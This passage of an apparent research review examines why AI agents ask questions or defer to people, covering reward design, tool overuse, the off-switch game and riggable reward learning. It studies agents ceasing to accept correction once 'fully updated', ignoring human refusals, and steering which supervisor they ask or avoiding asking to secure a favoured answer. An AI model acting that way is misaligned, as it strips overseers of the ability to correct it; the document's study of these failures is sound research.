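Neither part of the reward depends on solving the task. An agent that asked about all four gaps and then submitted nonsense would earn 4 × 0.3 + 1 = 2.2, while an agent that somehow solved the task without asking would earn nothing. In these tasks, every relevant question is also useful, because the agent needs every missing detail. In other tasks, a question can be about a real gap that doesn't affect the result, like the booking agent's question about which train the traveller took last time.

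The reward also favours asking more strongly than Ask-F1 does. For example, one agent might ask two questions and find two of the four gaps, while another asks nine and finds all four.

| | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 | Training reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two questions, two gaps found | 100% | 50% | 67% | 1.1 |
| Nine questions, four gaps found | 44% | 100% | 62% | 1.7 |

The first agent has the better Ask-F1, but training would favour the second.

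### What the trained model learned

Elfeki and colleagues conclude that the model "learns to detect unresolvable uncertainty" and act on it, instead of learning domain-specific rules. This is true only if training improved the model's questions, the improvement carries over to other domains, and what carries over is an ability to detect uncertainty.

The questions did improve, with Ask-F1 rising from 18% to 46% on the SQL tasks and from 4% to 21% on the software tasks. The share of tasks solved rose from 11% to 24% for SQL and from 1% to 7% for software. Each domain had only 30 test tasks, so these gains amount to about four more SQL tasks and two more software tasks. The Ask-F1 results are more reliable because each test set contains over a hundred gaps.

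The evidence that the improvement carries over is mixed. The model trained only on SQL tasks reached an Ask-F1 of 12% on software tasks, up from 4%. The model trained only on software reached 30% on SQL tasks, up from 18%. So some of what the models learned was not specific to either domain, and memorised database terms, for example, cannot explain all of the improvement. But in each case, the gain was a little less than half of what training in the same domain produced. The rest of the same-domain gain could well come from the domain-specific rules that the researchers say the model did not learn.

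The step from transfer to uncertainty is the weakest. None of these scores measures the model's confidence, and the two domains share much more than uncertainty. They use the same question tool and the same reply to irrelevant questions, and annotators created the gaps by the same rules. Every task has at least three gaps, so an agent is never wrong to start asking.

One rival explanation is a general tendency to ask. The untrained model's Ask-F1 on software tasks was 4%, so its recall must have been very low or its questions almost all irrelevant. If its precision stayed at 40%, asking about 7% of the gaps instead of 2% would raise its Ask-F1 from 4% to 12% with no improvement in its choice of questions.

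*HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, shows that an agent can be made to ask much more without any training. The team gave the coding agent Codex an extra question tool and told it that it would fail if it did not ask and that it must not infer answers from existing code. Codex went from asking 0.5 questions per attempt to 4.7, and from solving 7% of the tasks to 53%. With the same instructions, Claude Code asked only 0.9 more questions per attempt and solved 12% of the tasks. Codex must already have been able to notice many of the gaps, so an inability to notice them does not fully explain why it rarely asked before.

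Asking more often cannot fully explain the trained model's results, because the paper reports that precision rose as well as recall, even in the new domain. But precision can rise because the model phrases its questions better. The question tool rejects broad questions and accepts each question for at most one gap, so a model that learned to ask about one specific detail at a time would have higher precision in both domains, even if it were no better at noticing what it did not know.

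The model may also have learned to recognise how gaps are worded. Annotators could not leave obvious placeholders, but an undefined word such as "overcrowded" or a pair of conflicting requirements is still a visible cue. An agent that relies on the cue would ask about "overcrowded" even if another file defined it. Training did give the model some reason to check, because the tool treats such questions as irrelevant and the reward therefore discourages them. A direct test would be to give the trained model the same tasks with every detail supplied and count its questions. It should ask almost nothing if it was detecting uncertainty, but still ask several times per task if it had acquired a habit.

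The experiment therefore shows that rewards can teach a model to ask more relevant questions, and that part of this ability carries over to a different kind of task. The model may be detecting uncertainty, but a combination of asking more often, asking more narrowly and reacting to familiar wording could also explain the results.

### Robots with a question budget

A different reward makes questions worth much less than success. *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a task called Ask-to-Act. A simulated robot receives a request such as "Bring the cup and place it on the coffee table" in a home with several cups. It has to explore, work out which cup the user means and deliver it. It can ask yes-or-no questions about an object's appearance, location or size, and a language model answers them.

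At each step, the robot's reward is the sum of the terms that apply:

- 10 for completing the task
- 2.5 for reaching a subgoal, such as picking up the right cup
- a share of 1 point for each useful question
- −0.05 for each question over a budget
- −0.01 for every step.

The budget is normally the smallest number of questions that can identify the object. If that number is three, each of the first three useful questions earns a third of a point, and later ones earn nothing. Questions can therefore earn at most 1 point, a tenth of what success earns. In the HiL-Bench training run, questions were the only source of reward.

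The researchers found that they could not leave questions out of the reward. These are the results in homes that the robot had not seen during training:

| Reward used in training | Success rate | Questions asked, as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Success only, with a small penalty per step | 0% | 0 |
| Subgoals | 34.9% | 3.8 |
| Full reward, including useful questions | 89.8% | 2.6 |

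When rewarded only for success, the robot never completed a task and never asked a question. It had to explore, ask the right questions and carry out a long series of actions before it could earn the reward, so it had little chance of discovering that questions help. A robot trained with the full reward but without the ability to ask succeeded 33.7% of the time, about as often as a program that picked a matching object at random, so the questions clearly provided information the robot needed.

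Even so, the trained robot asked about two and a half times as many questions as necessary. This could be a habit, but the reward could also explain it. Each question over the budget loses the robot 0.05, plus 0.01 for the extra step, while success earns 10. Leaving aside subgoals, an extra question is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than 0.6 percentage points. A robot that asks to improve its decisions could therefore ask many more questions than the minimum because the penalty is so small. Robots trained with larger budgets succeeded more often and asked more questions.

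The multiple alone doesn't show whether a robot asks out of habit or because the penalty for asking is low. An experimenter could test this by putting the robot in a room with only one cup. A robot that asks for information would have no reason to ask there, but one with a habit might still ask whether the cup is red.

### Hints and finished answers

An agent that is offloading asks because the answer saves it work. In the 1980s, the psychologist Sharon Nelson-Le Gall distinguished *instrumental* help-seeking, in which a child asks for just enough help to solve the problem alone, from *executive* help-seeking, in which the child wants someone else to solve it. Ruth Butler later connected these kinds of help-seeking with pupils' reasons for asking for help or avoiding it.

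Offloading leads to executive requests, but pupils also make them for other reasons, so an executive request is not enough to establish offloading. A pupil who usually wants to learn may ask for the finished answer because he has one problem left and a bus to catch. A pupil who cannot follow the hints may ask for it because no other request would be useful.

An experimenter can test whether a pupil wants to learn or to save work by changing how long help is available. Suppose a pupil takes 10 minutes to solve a problem alone. With a hint, the first problem takes 6 minutes, and the pupil learns enough to solve similar ones alone in 3. Copying a finished answer takes 1 minute but teaches nothing. The table shows the total time if the teacher leaves after the first problem.

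| Number of problems | Hint for the first | Finished answer for the first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 minutes | 1 minute |
| 2 | 9 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 5 | 18 minutes | 41 minutes |

If a pupil has five problems to solve and the teacher is about to leave, the hint saves the most work. If the teacher stays, the pupil can copy all five answers in five minutes. A pupil who wants to save work overall should therefore take the hint in the first case and the finished answers in the second. A pupil who wants to learn should take the hint in both cases, and one who only wants to avoid the next few minutes of effort should take the finished answer in both.

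An AI agent offloads work only if the amount of work affects its behaviour. Its objective might include a penalty for time or computation, like the penalty on search in Wang and colleagues' model, or training might have favoured short solutions. If neither is true, the agent gains nothing by being spared the work, and its unnecessary requests must have another cause.

### Using tools for what a model can do alone

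Language models often call tools, such as a web search or a program that runs code, for problems they can solve without them. *SMART* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) defines the rate of this *tool overuse* as the share of all questions that a model answers correctly without tools but still calls a tool for when it has one.

On a set of school maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B called a tool it didn't need 66% of the time and Mistral-7B 30%. Llama solved 82% of the problems without tools, so it must have called a tool on about four in five of the problems it could do alone. Qian and colleagues suggest that the model may be unsure of its own abilities, which would be uncertainty, or that looking something up may seem easier than reasoning it out, which would be offloading.

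Several of the reported observations are hard to explain as offloading. One model ran code to compute 30 × 40/2, with the stated aim of ensuring accuracy. That looks more like caution, although a model's explanation is weak evidence of its motive. On 50 easy problems, two agent systems called tools unnecessarily and took about ten times as long as the underlying model alone. Using a code tool also leaves much of the work to the model, which has to decide what to calculate and write the program.

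The researchers then trained models on worked examples that explain, step by step, when a tool is necessary. One of the tools lets the model ask the user a question. After training, Llama-3.1-70B made 0.94 tool calls per maths problem, down from 3.53. On vague requests that lacked two to four details, its tool calls rose from 2.71 to 3.51. A change in its general tendency to ask could not have lowered one number and raised the other. But the model could have learned to tell maths problems from vague requests by their topic and wording, without using its own confidence.

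In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) measured more precisely what models can do alone. They had each model attempt each maths problem 1,024 times without tools, then let it decide whether to run code. The models did not consistently call the tool less on problems they nearly always solved alone, as they should have if they called it because they needed it. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls per problem even where it was right more than 90% of the time without help, and it often made none on problems it almost never solved.

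Zeng and colleagues interpret this as an illusion in which models underestimate their own knowledge. A habit of calling tools would produce the same results, because a habit need not depend on ability. To show that the model has a false belief about its ability, the researchers would also have to measure its confidence. They trained one model, ReTool-32B, to prefer correct solutions with few calls. This reduced its calls by 82.8%, and its accuracy rose by 3 points. But the same training would also weaken a habit of calling tools, so the result doesn't show which explanation is right.

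Their training experiments give better evidence about where such a habit could come from. Many models learn to use tools through reinforcement learning that rewards only the correctness of the final answer. The model produces a group of solutions to the same problem, and training makes a solution more likely if its reward is above the group's average. The size of the adjustment depends on

(reward − average reward in the group)/standard deviation of the rewards.

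A correct solution with ten unnecessary calls gets the same reward as a correct solution with none, so training reinforces both equally. If calls make a correct answer even slightly more likely on average, they become more frequent. During this kind of training, Qwen2.5-7B went from 2.2 to 6.8 rounds of tool calls per problem.

The researchers then gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and deducted 0.05 for each call in a correct solution. A model that is right 90% of the time alone should make a call only if that raises its accuracy above 92.3%, because the expected reward is 1.95 × accuracy − 1 with one call and 2 × accuracy − 1 without. A correct answer after 16 calls still receives 0.2, far more than a wrong answer, so the rule doesn't discourage tool use on problems where the model needs it.

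| Qwen2.5-7B after training | Rewarded for correctness only | Also charged for calls |
|---|---|---|
| School maths | 92.3% correct, 2.2 rounds of calls | 92.4% correct, 0.3 rounds |
| 2024 competition problems | 40.0% correct, 4.5 rounds | 35.8% correct, 2.3 rounds |
| 2025 competition problems | 23.3% correct, 8.6 rounds | 24.2% correct, 2.5 rounds |

Across the three tests, the model made two-thirds fewer calls and lost an average of 1.1 percentage points of accuracy. The small penalty removed most of the calls on easy problems, so those calls had contributed almost nothing. The lower accuracy on the 2024 problems may mean some calls were useful, but that test has only 30 problems.

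This habit forms differently from the one in HiL-Bench. Elfeki and colleagues rewarded questions directly, while the standard training in Zeng and colleagues' experiment rewarded only correct answers, which also reinforced the unnecessary calls made along the way. The same could happen with questions to a person if training does not penalize taking up the person's time.

### Marks of a habit and of offloading

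The motives predict different behaviour when asking stops being useful or stops saving effort. The comparison below assumes that the agent can do the task after a short explanation and that it knows about each change.

| What changes | Trained habit | Offloading | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expert's answers become useless | Keeps asking | Stops | Stops |
| The expert has just taught the agent how to do the task | Keeps asking | Asks again | Stops |
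| Asking takes as much work as doing the task | Keeps asking | Stops | Keeps asking |
| The expert offers a hint or a finished answer | Takes whichever earned reward in training | Takes the finished answer | Takes whichever removes more doubt |

The best test for a habit is whether the agent keeps asking when it knows the answers will be useless. With HiL-Bench, an experimenter could tell the trained model that ask_human will reply "irrelevant question" to everything, then count its questions. The training reward didn't depend on whether the model used the answers, so it might well keep asking. But a habit can depend on a narrow cue, and the model may stop if the warning makes the situation look too different from training.

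Repeated questions are harder to interpret. Qian and colleagues found a model that searched for "current richest person" twice in a row because the first results named several people. It had failed to extract the answer, so it wasn't trying to avoid work it could already do. A language model may also ask again in a new session because it has no record of the earlier explanation.

The experimenter should teach the agent a method, take the expert away and check that the agent can solve a similar problem alone. If it can, but asks about the next such problem as soon as the expert returns, lack of ability is no longer a good explanation. The experimenter can then require the agent to write out a full attempt before each question, so that asking saves no effort. An agent that was asking to avoid the work should stop, while one that asks out of habit should write the attempt and ask anyway.

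## Deference to people, and asking to get a wanted answer

Deference and influence are motives that concern the person who answers. An agent that defers leaves the decision to that person, while an agent that seeks influence tries to get the answer it favours by choosing how to word its question, whom to ask and when.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models deference with a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose its action and wait for a person to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot tries to maximise *U*, the action's value to the person, but is unsure what *U* is. Switching off is worth 0. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treats the game as a model of deferring a decision to a human supervisor, so "switching off" can mean rejecting a proposal.

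A rational person allows the action if *U* is positive and stops it if *U* is negative. Consulting that person is therefore worth

E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0),

which is the value of information when the person's choice is the answer. Suppose *U* is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2. Consulting is worth 6, because the person allows the good action and stops the bad one. The robot should accept a query cost of up to 4, which is the loss the person prevents on average.

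Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that consulting a rational person never makes the robot worse off, and that it helps whenever the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative. Their model has no penalty for asking, so the robot has reason to wait even when its doubt is small.

People make mistakes, so suppose the person chooses wrongly with probability ε, and the robot has confidence *p*, at least 50%, that the action is good. If a good action is worth +10 and a bad one −10, acting has an expected value of 10(2*p* − 1) and consulting the person has an expected value of 10(*p* − ε). The robot should therefore defer only if ε is below 1 − *p*, meaning that the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot is.

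| Robot's confidence | Act at once | Consult a person who never errs | Consult a person who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. They also analyse a person who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about *U* is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the value of consulting is

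σ²*S* − |μ|*C*.

Here *S* is the average rate at which the chance of approval rises with *U*, and *C* is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if a random event, such as lightning, reversed its choice as often as the person does. Uncertainty therefore favours deference only if the person's choices track what is good for them.

Even a very small error rate in a person's answers can end an assistant's deference if a mistaken refusal loses much more than a correct one saves. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, describes an assistant, Rob, considering a hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking her first is worth 40.5 if her answers are reliable. If more than about 1.2% of them are misleading, Rob does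 better by booking without asking, because a mistaken refusal loses 45 on average and a correct one saves only 5.

Neth also distinguishes deferring from asking for information. If 2% of Alice's answers are misleading, following her answer is worth slightly less than 40. Hearing her answer and then deciding is worth exactly 40, because Rob would book no matter what she said. So an agent may have no objection to asking but still ignore a refusal.

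### When the agent has learned enough

Deference that comes from uncertainty may not last. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents it as a response by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to the research group of Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of the off-switch game. The argument runs as follows:

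1. The agent defers only because the person's choice is evidence about what the person wants.
2. The agent can also get such evidence in other ways, for example by watching what people do, so its uncertainty shrinks.
3. Eventually no evidence it can get would change its estimate. It then chooses the action that is best on average across the remaining possibilities, just as it would if it had a fixed goal.
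4. From then on, consulting the person is worth nothing to the agent, and deferring to someone who can err makes it expect to do worse.
5. The final estimate may still be wrong, because designers don't know how to build a model that is sure to lead to the right one.

If all five steps hold, the agent stops accepting correction while people still have reason to correct it. An agent that can foresee this might resist even earlier, so that it can finish learning and act on what it has learned.

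To illustrate the problem, Astral Codex Ten describes an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. Such an AI might ask about the colour, but it would have no reason to ask whether people want paperclips at all.

The off-switch game supports much of the argument. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot that is certain of *U* should wait only if the person is rational. They acknowledge that their model makes the person the only source of information. With other sources, the robot might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide. In the example with payoffs of +10 and −10, a robot that could learn the truth this way would expect a payoff of 6, the same as from consulting a person who never errs and more than the 5.5 from consulting one who errs 5% of the time.

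A designer could keep the agent artificially unsure, but this makes it less useful. Suppose an agent's evidence justifies 90% confidence, its designer has fixed its confidence at 60%, and asking a question reduces the payoff by 2. The agent calculates that asking is worth 4 and acting 2, so it asks. At 90% confidence, asking is worth 7 and acting 8, so it should have acted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that the loss from excess uncertainty grows more steeply when the agent has more actions to choose from.

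### Is it bad if deference ends?

Some defenders of the approach accept that deference would end but deny that this is a problem. They argue that if the agent has correctly learned what people want, a person who overrules it can only make things worse. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves a version of this for a robot that infers a person's preferences from their orders. With a correct model, the best such robot does at least as well on average as one that obeys every order, and better overall if the person sometimes errs. As it learns, it obeys less, until it follows only correct orders.

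The disagreement is therefore mainly about the fifth step, whether the model is correct. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots chose among ten actions, and the person's preferences depended on ten features of each action. Robots whose model lacked some of these features obeyed too little, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. For example, a robot that compares roads only by speed and price would treat an order to avoid a dangerous road as a mistake. Robots whose model included irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than a robot that always obeyed.

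Milli and colleagues suggest a check for features missing from the robot's model. The robot obeys the first ten orders unconditionally. For each one, it tests whether the order is the best choice under the preferences it would infer from that order alone. If the model is complete, nearly every order should pass. If many fail, the model probably lacks a feature, and the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this check improved results when features were missing and did no harm otherwise. But it can only find gaps that affect the early orders, so it would miss a feature that first matters in a rare emergency.

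Neth objects that this leaves designers with the problem uncertainty was meant to avoid, which is having to write down human preferences correctly. Once people can send misleading signals, whether the agent defers depends on its initial beliefs about those preferences, and these are presumably just as hard to get right. Neth adds that some agents, such as those that give extra weight to the worst outcome, may not value learning.

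Neth's example shows that uncertainty is not enough for deference, but it can still be necessary. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, in its model, a robot dealing with an imperfectly rational person leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

### Deference as a fixed rule

An agent can also defer because of a rule, whether or not it has anything to learn. This avoids the first step of the argument, since the person's choice no longer has to be informative. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) makes deference a separate goal that takes strict priority over the task. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes how to modify any goal so that the agent accepts updates to it. The off-switch result, by contrast, requires an agent that already tries to do what a person wants. The essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need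 to be?* similarly argues for motives that lead an AI to reject certain actions outright, instead of relying on it to care about the same long-term outcomes as people.

The drawback is that an agent with such a rule also defers when the person is wrong. In the last row of the table above, deferring to a person who errs 5% of the time loses half a point per decision. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on how likely the agent is to be wrong when it is certain. Acting alone is still slightly better if the agent's model is wrong in 3% of such decisions (9.4 points against 9.2), but deferring is better if it is wrong in 10% (8.5 against 8).

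People may also want the final say over a decision even when the agent knows their tastes well. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, tested sixteen language models as shopping agents. They changed one condition at a time, such as whether the shopper could return the item or whether the product information settled a known concern. Fifteen people playing the shopper chose how much they would let the agent do on its own, and most of their answers were "confirm first".

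The models often bought the item even when it suited the shopper poorly, or when they had reported that the information was missing. An agent that deferred because it was uncertain should have stopped when the information was missing. But the instructions said that the user did not want interruptions unless necessary, and that only recommending an item left the task unfinished. Those instructions may partly explain the purchases.

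A simple program trained on 30–40 of one person's answers predicted that person's other answers with a median score of 0.79, better than any combination of model and prompt that the researchers tried. So an agent can also be uncertain about when a person wants to be consulted, and can reduce that uncertainty by learning.

### Choosing which parent to ask

So far, the person's answer has been evidence of what the person wants. If the answer instead determines what the agent earns reward for, the agent can gain by choosing where to get it. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) discusses agents that select the values they will come to have. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) formalizes the problem.

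In their example, a child asks only one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking is easier, so the child earns 10 with the banker's goal and 1 with the doctor's.

Armstrong and colleagues define two properties that a way of learning goals can have:

- Learning is *uninfluenceable* if facts outside the agent's control settle the goal, or at least its probabilities, and the agent's experience serves only as evidence about those facts.
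- Learning is *unriggable* if the agent's expected goal, averaged over everything that might happen, is the same whatever the agent does.

In symbols, let *h* be the agent's complete history of actions and observations, *R* a possible goal and μ a possible world. Learning is uninfluenceable if

*P*(*R* | *h*) = Σ *P*(*R* | μ)*P*(μ | *h*),

where the sum runs over the possible worlds and *P*(*R* | μ) does not depend on what the agent does. Learning is unriggable if the average of Σ *P*(*R* | *h*)*R* over histories is the same for every policy, from every point in the process.

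Which property holds in the example depends on what the child believes about the parents:

| The child's belief | Ask the mother | Ask the father | Learning is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | 5.5 | 5.5 | unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 10 | 1 | riggable |

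In the first row, a fact about the family determines the career, and asking either parent reveals it. In the second row, the child cannot improve the odds of an easy career, but if the parents disagree, the child's choice of which parent to ask still determines the goal. In the third row, the child in effect picks a career by choosing which parent to ask.

Even unriggable learning can go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the goals, so that it earns the point if the other side wins. "White wins" and "black wins" each still have a 50% chance of being the goal, so the learning is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the goals and plays to lose.

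When learning is riggable, the agent will accept a larger penalty for asking if that gets it the answer it favours. If asking the mother carries a one-point penalty, the child in the third row still asks her, for a total of 9 instead of 1, even though asking her is a point worse than asking the father under either goal.

### Pointless questions and avoided ones

Armstrong and colleagues tested this with a simulated agent on a small grid. One step north was money, worth 10 under the banker's goal, and one step south was a stethoscope, worth 1 under the doctor's. The father was one step west and the mother two steps east. Each move reduced the reward by 0.1.

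In one test, the agent knew that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". It walked to the mother, heard her answer and went back for the money, earning 9.5 in total. Going straight to the money would have earned 9.9 under the banker's goal, but that goal counted in full only after she had spoken. The agent learned nothing from her answer, although an observer might have thought it was carefully consulting her.

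In the reverse case, both parents would say "doctor", and the agent knew it. Until it asked, its reward was an equal mixture of the two goals, so taking the money was worth half of 10, minus 0.1 for the move, or 4.9. If it asked first, it could earn at most 0.7. It therefore took the money without asking, because it expected an answer that would lower its reward. Measured by the doctor's goal, it earned −0.1, when going straight to the stethoscope would have earned 0.9.

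These simulations show that a simple learning agent can discover both strategies. But the researchers designed the rewards to favour such behaviour, so we can't infer from the results how common it is.

Armstrong and colleagues address this by basing the goal on what would have happened under a fixed default policy. On the grid, the correct goal became whatever the mother would say if the agent went straight to her. The agent could still ask her, but it could not change the goal by asking someone else or by staying silent. With this definition, the agent went straight to the money in the first test and straight to the stethoscope in the second.

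The remedy requires designers to decide many things in advance, including what counts as asking. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. This is a problem for anyone who wants an agent to accept correction, because the channel people use to correct its goal may also let the agent steer them.

No published experiments seem to test whether language models choose an expert, or avoid asking one, because of the answer they expect. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) comes close. Its models consulted an expert even when a correct expert answer scored lower than a wrong answer of their own. But the experiment varied the expert's accuracy and the score penalties, not whether the expert was likely to give an answer the model favoured.

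### Tests for deference and influence

An experimenter can test why an agent defers by telling it exactly what the person wants. An agent that deferred out of uncertainty should then stop, while one that follows a rule to defer should continue. The agent must also have all the relevant facts that the person has because, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note, even an agent that knows someone's wishes perfectly may lack a fact that makes its plan disastrous. The person must also say that they don't mind whether the agent asks. Otherwise it may ask because it knows or suspects that they want the final say.

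The experimenter can also make the person less reliable. An agent that defers because it is uncertain should stop once the person is more likely to be wrong than it is, at least when both kinds of mistake are equally bad. An agent that follows a fixed rule should keep asking, and should accept even a refusal it has good reason to think is wrong.

Testing for influence requires a choice between experts who are equally informative but differ in how likely they are to give the answer the agent wants. Suppose an agent handles refund claims, half of which are valid, and can consult one of two supervisors.

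| | Lenient supervisor | Strict supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Approves valid claims | 100% | 60% |
| Approves invalid claims | 40% | 0% |
| Approves claims overall | 70% | 30% |
| Is right | 80% | 80% |
| Information about the claim | 0.40 bits | 0.40 bits |

If wrongly paying a claim is as bad as wrongly refusing one, an agent that wants correct decisions has no reason to prefer either supervisor. An agent that wants approvals will choose the lenient one, even at a higher query cost. If one mistake is worse than the other, an honest agent may have a preference too, so the experimenter has to keep the two mistakes equally bad.

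An agent could also consistently choose the lenient supervisor out of habit, if that supervisor's approvals earned reward in training. To check, the experimenter can tell the agent that the two supervisors have swapped policies. An influence-seeker should switch to the newly lenient supervisor, while an agent with a habit tied to one person should keep asking the same person. If only the strict supervisor is available, an influence-seeker that is free to pay claims without approval may stop asking, even though the answer would be just as informative.

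## Experiments that vary confidence and price separately

As tasks get harder, confidence often falls and price often rises, so either could explain why an agent asks more questions on hard tasks. An experimenter can separate the two effects by testing every level of confidence with every level of price. This *factorial design* also shows whether the effect of confidence depends on the price, which an experimenter can't learn by varying only one of them.

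Suppose a wrong action loses 20 points and a question takes either 1 point or 8. Chow's asking threshold is then 95% at the low price and 60% at the high one. Four agents with different motives would behave as follows:

| Confidence and price | Weighs both | Doubt alone | Price alone | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, 1 point | asks | asks | asks | asks |
| 70%, 8 points | acts | asks | acts | asks |
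| 98%, 1 point | acts | acts | asks | asks |
| 98%, 8 points | acts | acts | acts | asks |

The agent that weighs both responds to the price when it is 70% confident but ignores the price when it is 98% confident. Statisticians call this an *interaction* because the effect of one factor depends on the level of the other. The experimenter has to choose levels that reveal it. If the confidence levels were 70% and 80%, the same agent would always ask at the low price and never at the high one, so it would look like an agent that considers only the price.

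It also matters whether the experimenter changes the error cost or the query cost. The gain from asking is (1 − *p*)*w* − *c*, where *p* is confidence, *w* the error cost and *c* the query cost. Raising the chance of a mistake from 10% to 40% adds 3 points to the gain if a mistake loses 10, and 15 points if it loses 50. A higher query cost reduces the gain by the same amount at every level of confidence. A cost-benefit account therefore predicts a strong interaction between doubt and error cost. It predicts an interaction between doubt and query cost only when the change in query cost pushes some gains below zero and not others.

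### A bartender and a kitchen cabinet

In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) tested for the interaction in people. In one experiment, 125 participants chose replies to questions such as "What drinks do you have?" from a customer at a bar serving, say, cocktails and soft drinks. Participants could list every drink, list only one kind, or ask what the customer wanted. Customers were either equally likely to want either kind or almost certain to want one of them. The bar had either two or four drinks of each kind, which made a complete answer shorter or longer. Each participant saw all four combinations.

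With the long list, the odds of asking were about five times higher when participants were uncertain what the customer wanted (95% interval roughly 2 to 12). Uncertainty made no clear difference with the short list (interval 0.4 to 1.8). The intervals don't overlap, which is good evidence that the effect of uncertainty depended on the length of the list. Uncertain participants with a short list could list everything instead of asking, and their odds of doing so were about seven times higher than those of participants who knew what the customer wanted.

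The researchers explain this with *expected regret*, also called the expected value of perfect information. Let ε be the chance that the customer wants the less likely kind of drink, and δ the penalty for reciting the full list. The right partial list earns a reward of 1, the wrong one earns 0, and the full list earns 1 − δ. The partial list for the more likely kind therefore loses ε on average, and the full list always loses δ. The bartender takes the better option, so the expected regret is the smaller of ε and δ.

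In the fitted model, the chance of asking is 1/(1 + exp(−3.6(regret − 0.18))). These are the values that follow from the average estimates:

| | ε | δ | Expected regret | Chance of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long list, uncertain customer | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 62% |
| Long list, predictable customer | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 49% |
| Short list, uncertain customer | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 44% |
| Short list, predictable customer | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 44% |

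Uncertainty makes no difference in the last two rows because the short list is a safe and easy answer either way.

Tsvilodub and colleagues compared this model with one version that lacked the burden of the list (δ = 0) and another that lacked uncertainty (ε = 0). The full model predicted the responses clearly better than both. Removing either quantity makes the expected regret zero in every row, so neither reduced version can predict any change in the rate of asking. The comparison therefore shows that both quantities are necessary within this model, but not whether people combine them by taking the smaller one or in some other way. A third alternative, which averaged the regret over all possible answers instead of using the best one, also did worse. The full model predicted how often people asked, but it did not predict their tendency, in other replies, to prefer whichever kind of drink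 the story mentioned last.

In an experiment on instructions, another 120 people rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to act, ask a clarifying question, or do something else. In one scenario, a friend says "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets, and a mistake means opening the wrong one. In a high-stakes scenario, a mistake means breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer.

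| Change | Clarifying question | Direct action |
|---|---|---|
| From no uncertainty to low uncertainty | +19.9 | −25.9 |
| From low uncertainty to high uncertainty | 0.0 | −7.9 |
| From low stakes to high stakes | +4.5 | −6.6 |

A second possible cabinet raised the clarifying question's rating by about 20 points, and a third added nothing. The researchers infer that people first decide whether they know enough to act, and compare the possible actions only if they do. Chow's rule predicts the same pattern without assuming that people are especially sensitive to slight doubt. A guess has a 50% chance of being right with two cabinets and 33% with three, so any confidence threshold above 50% would lead people to ask in both cases. Testing whether slight doubt is enough to make people ask would require scenarios in which they are 80% or 95% sure.

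The steadier fall in direct action is harder to interpret, because participants rated each cabinet separately and saw their ratings as slices of a pie chart. If a person always had 50 points of willingness to act and divided them equally, each cabinet would get 50 points when there was one, 25 when there were two, and about 17 when there were three. Those drops of 25 and 8 points almost exactly match the observed drops.

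The interaction is also weak in this experiment. Going from no uncertainty to low uncertainty raised the rating of the clarifying question by 18.6 points at low stakes and 21.2 at high stakes, with widely overlapping intervals. In the kitchen, opening a second cabinet takes about as long as asking, so on a strict cost-benefit account there is little reason to ask. People may have asked out of politeness or habit. The same uncertainty raised the rating of the clarifying question by 22.7 points more than that of an irrelevant one ("Why should I do that?"), so people were not simply more talkative.

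Tsvilodub and colleagues varied the drawbacks of answering or acting but, as they point out, not the burden of asking. Their results show that people respond to doubt and to the alternatives to asking, but not how people would respond if asking were more burdensome.

### Telling a model how accurate it is

With language models, an experimenter can try to set confidence directly by stating it in the prompt. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju did this with eight models that made predictions about recorded human decisions, in areas such as hotel bookings, loans, film choices and content moderation. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate the case. The method recovers two hidden quantities:

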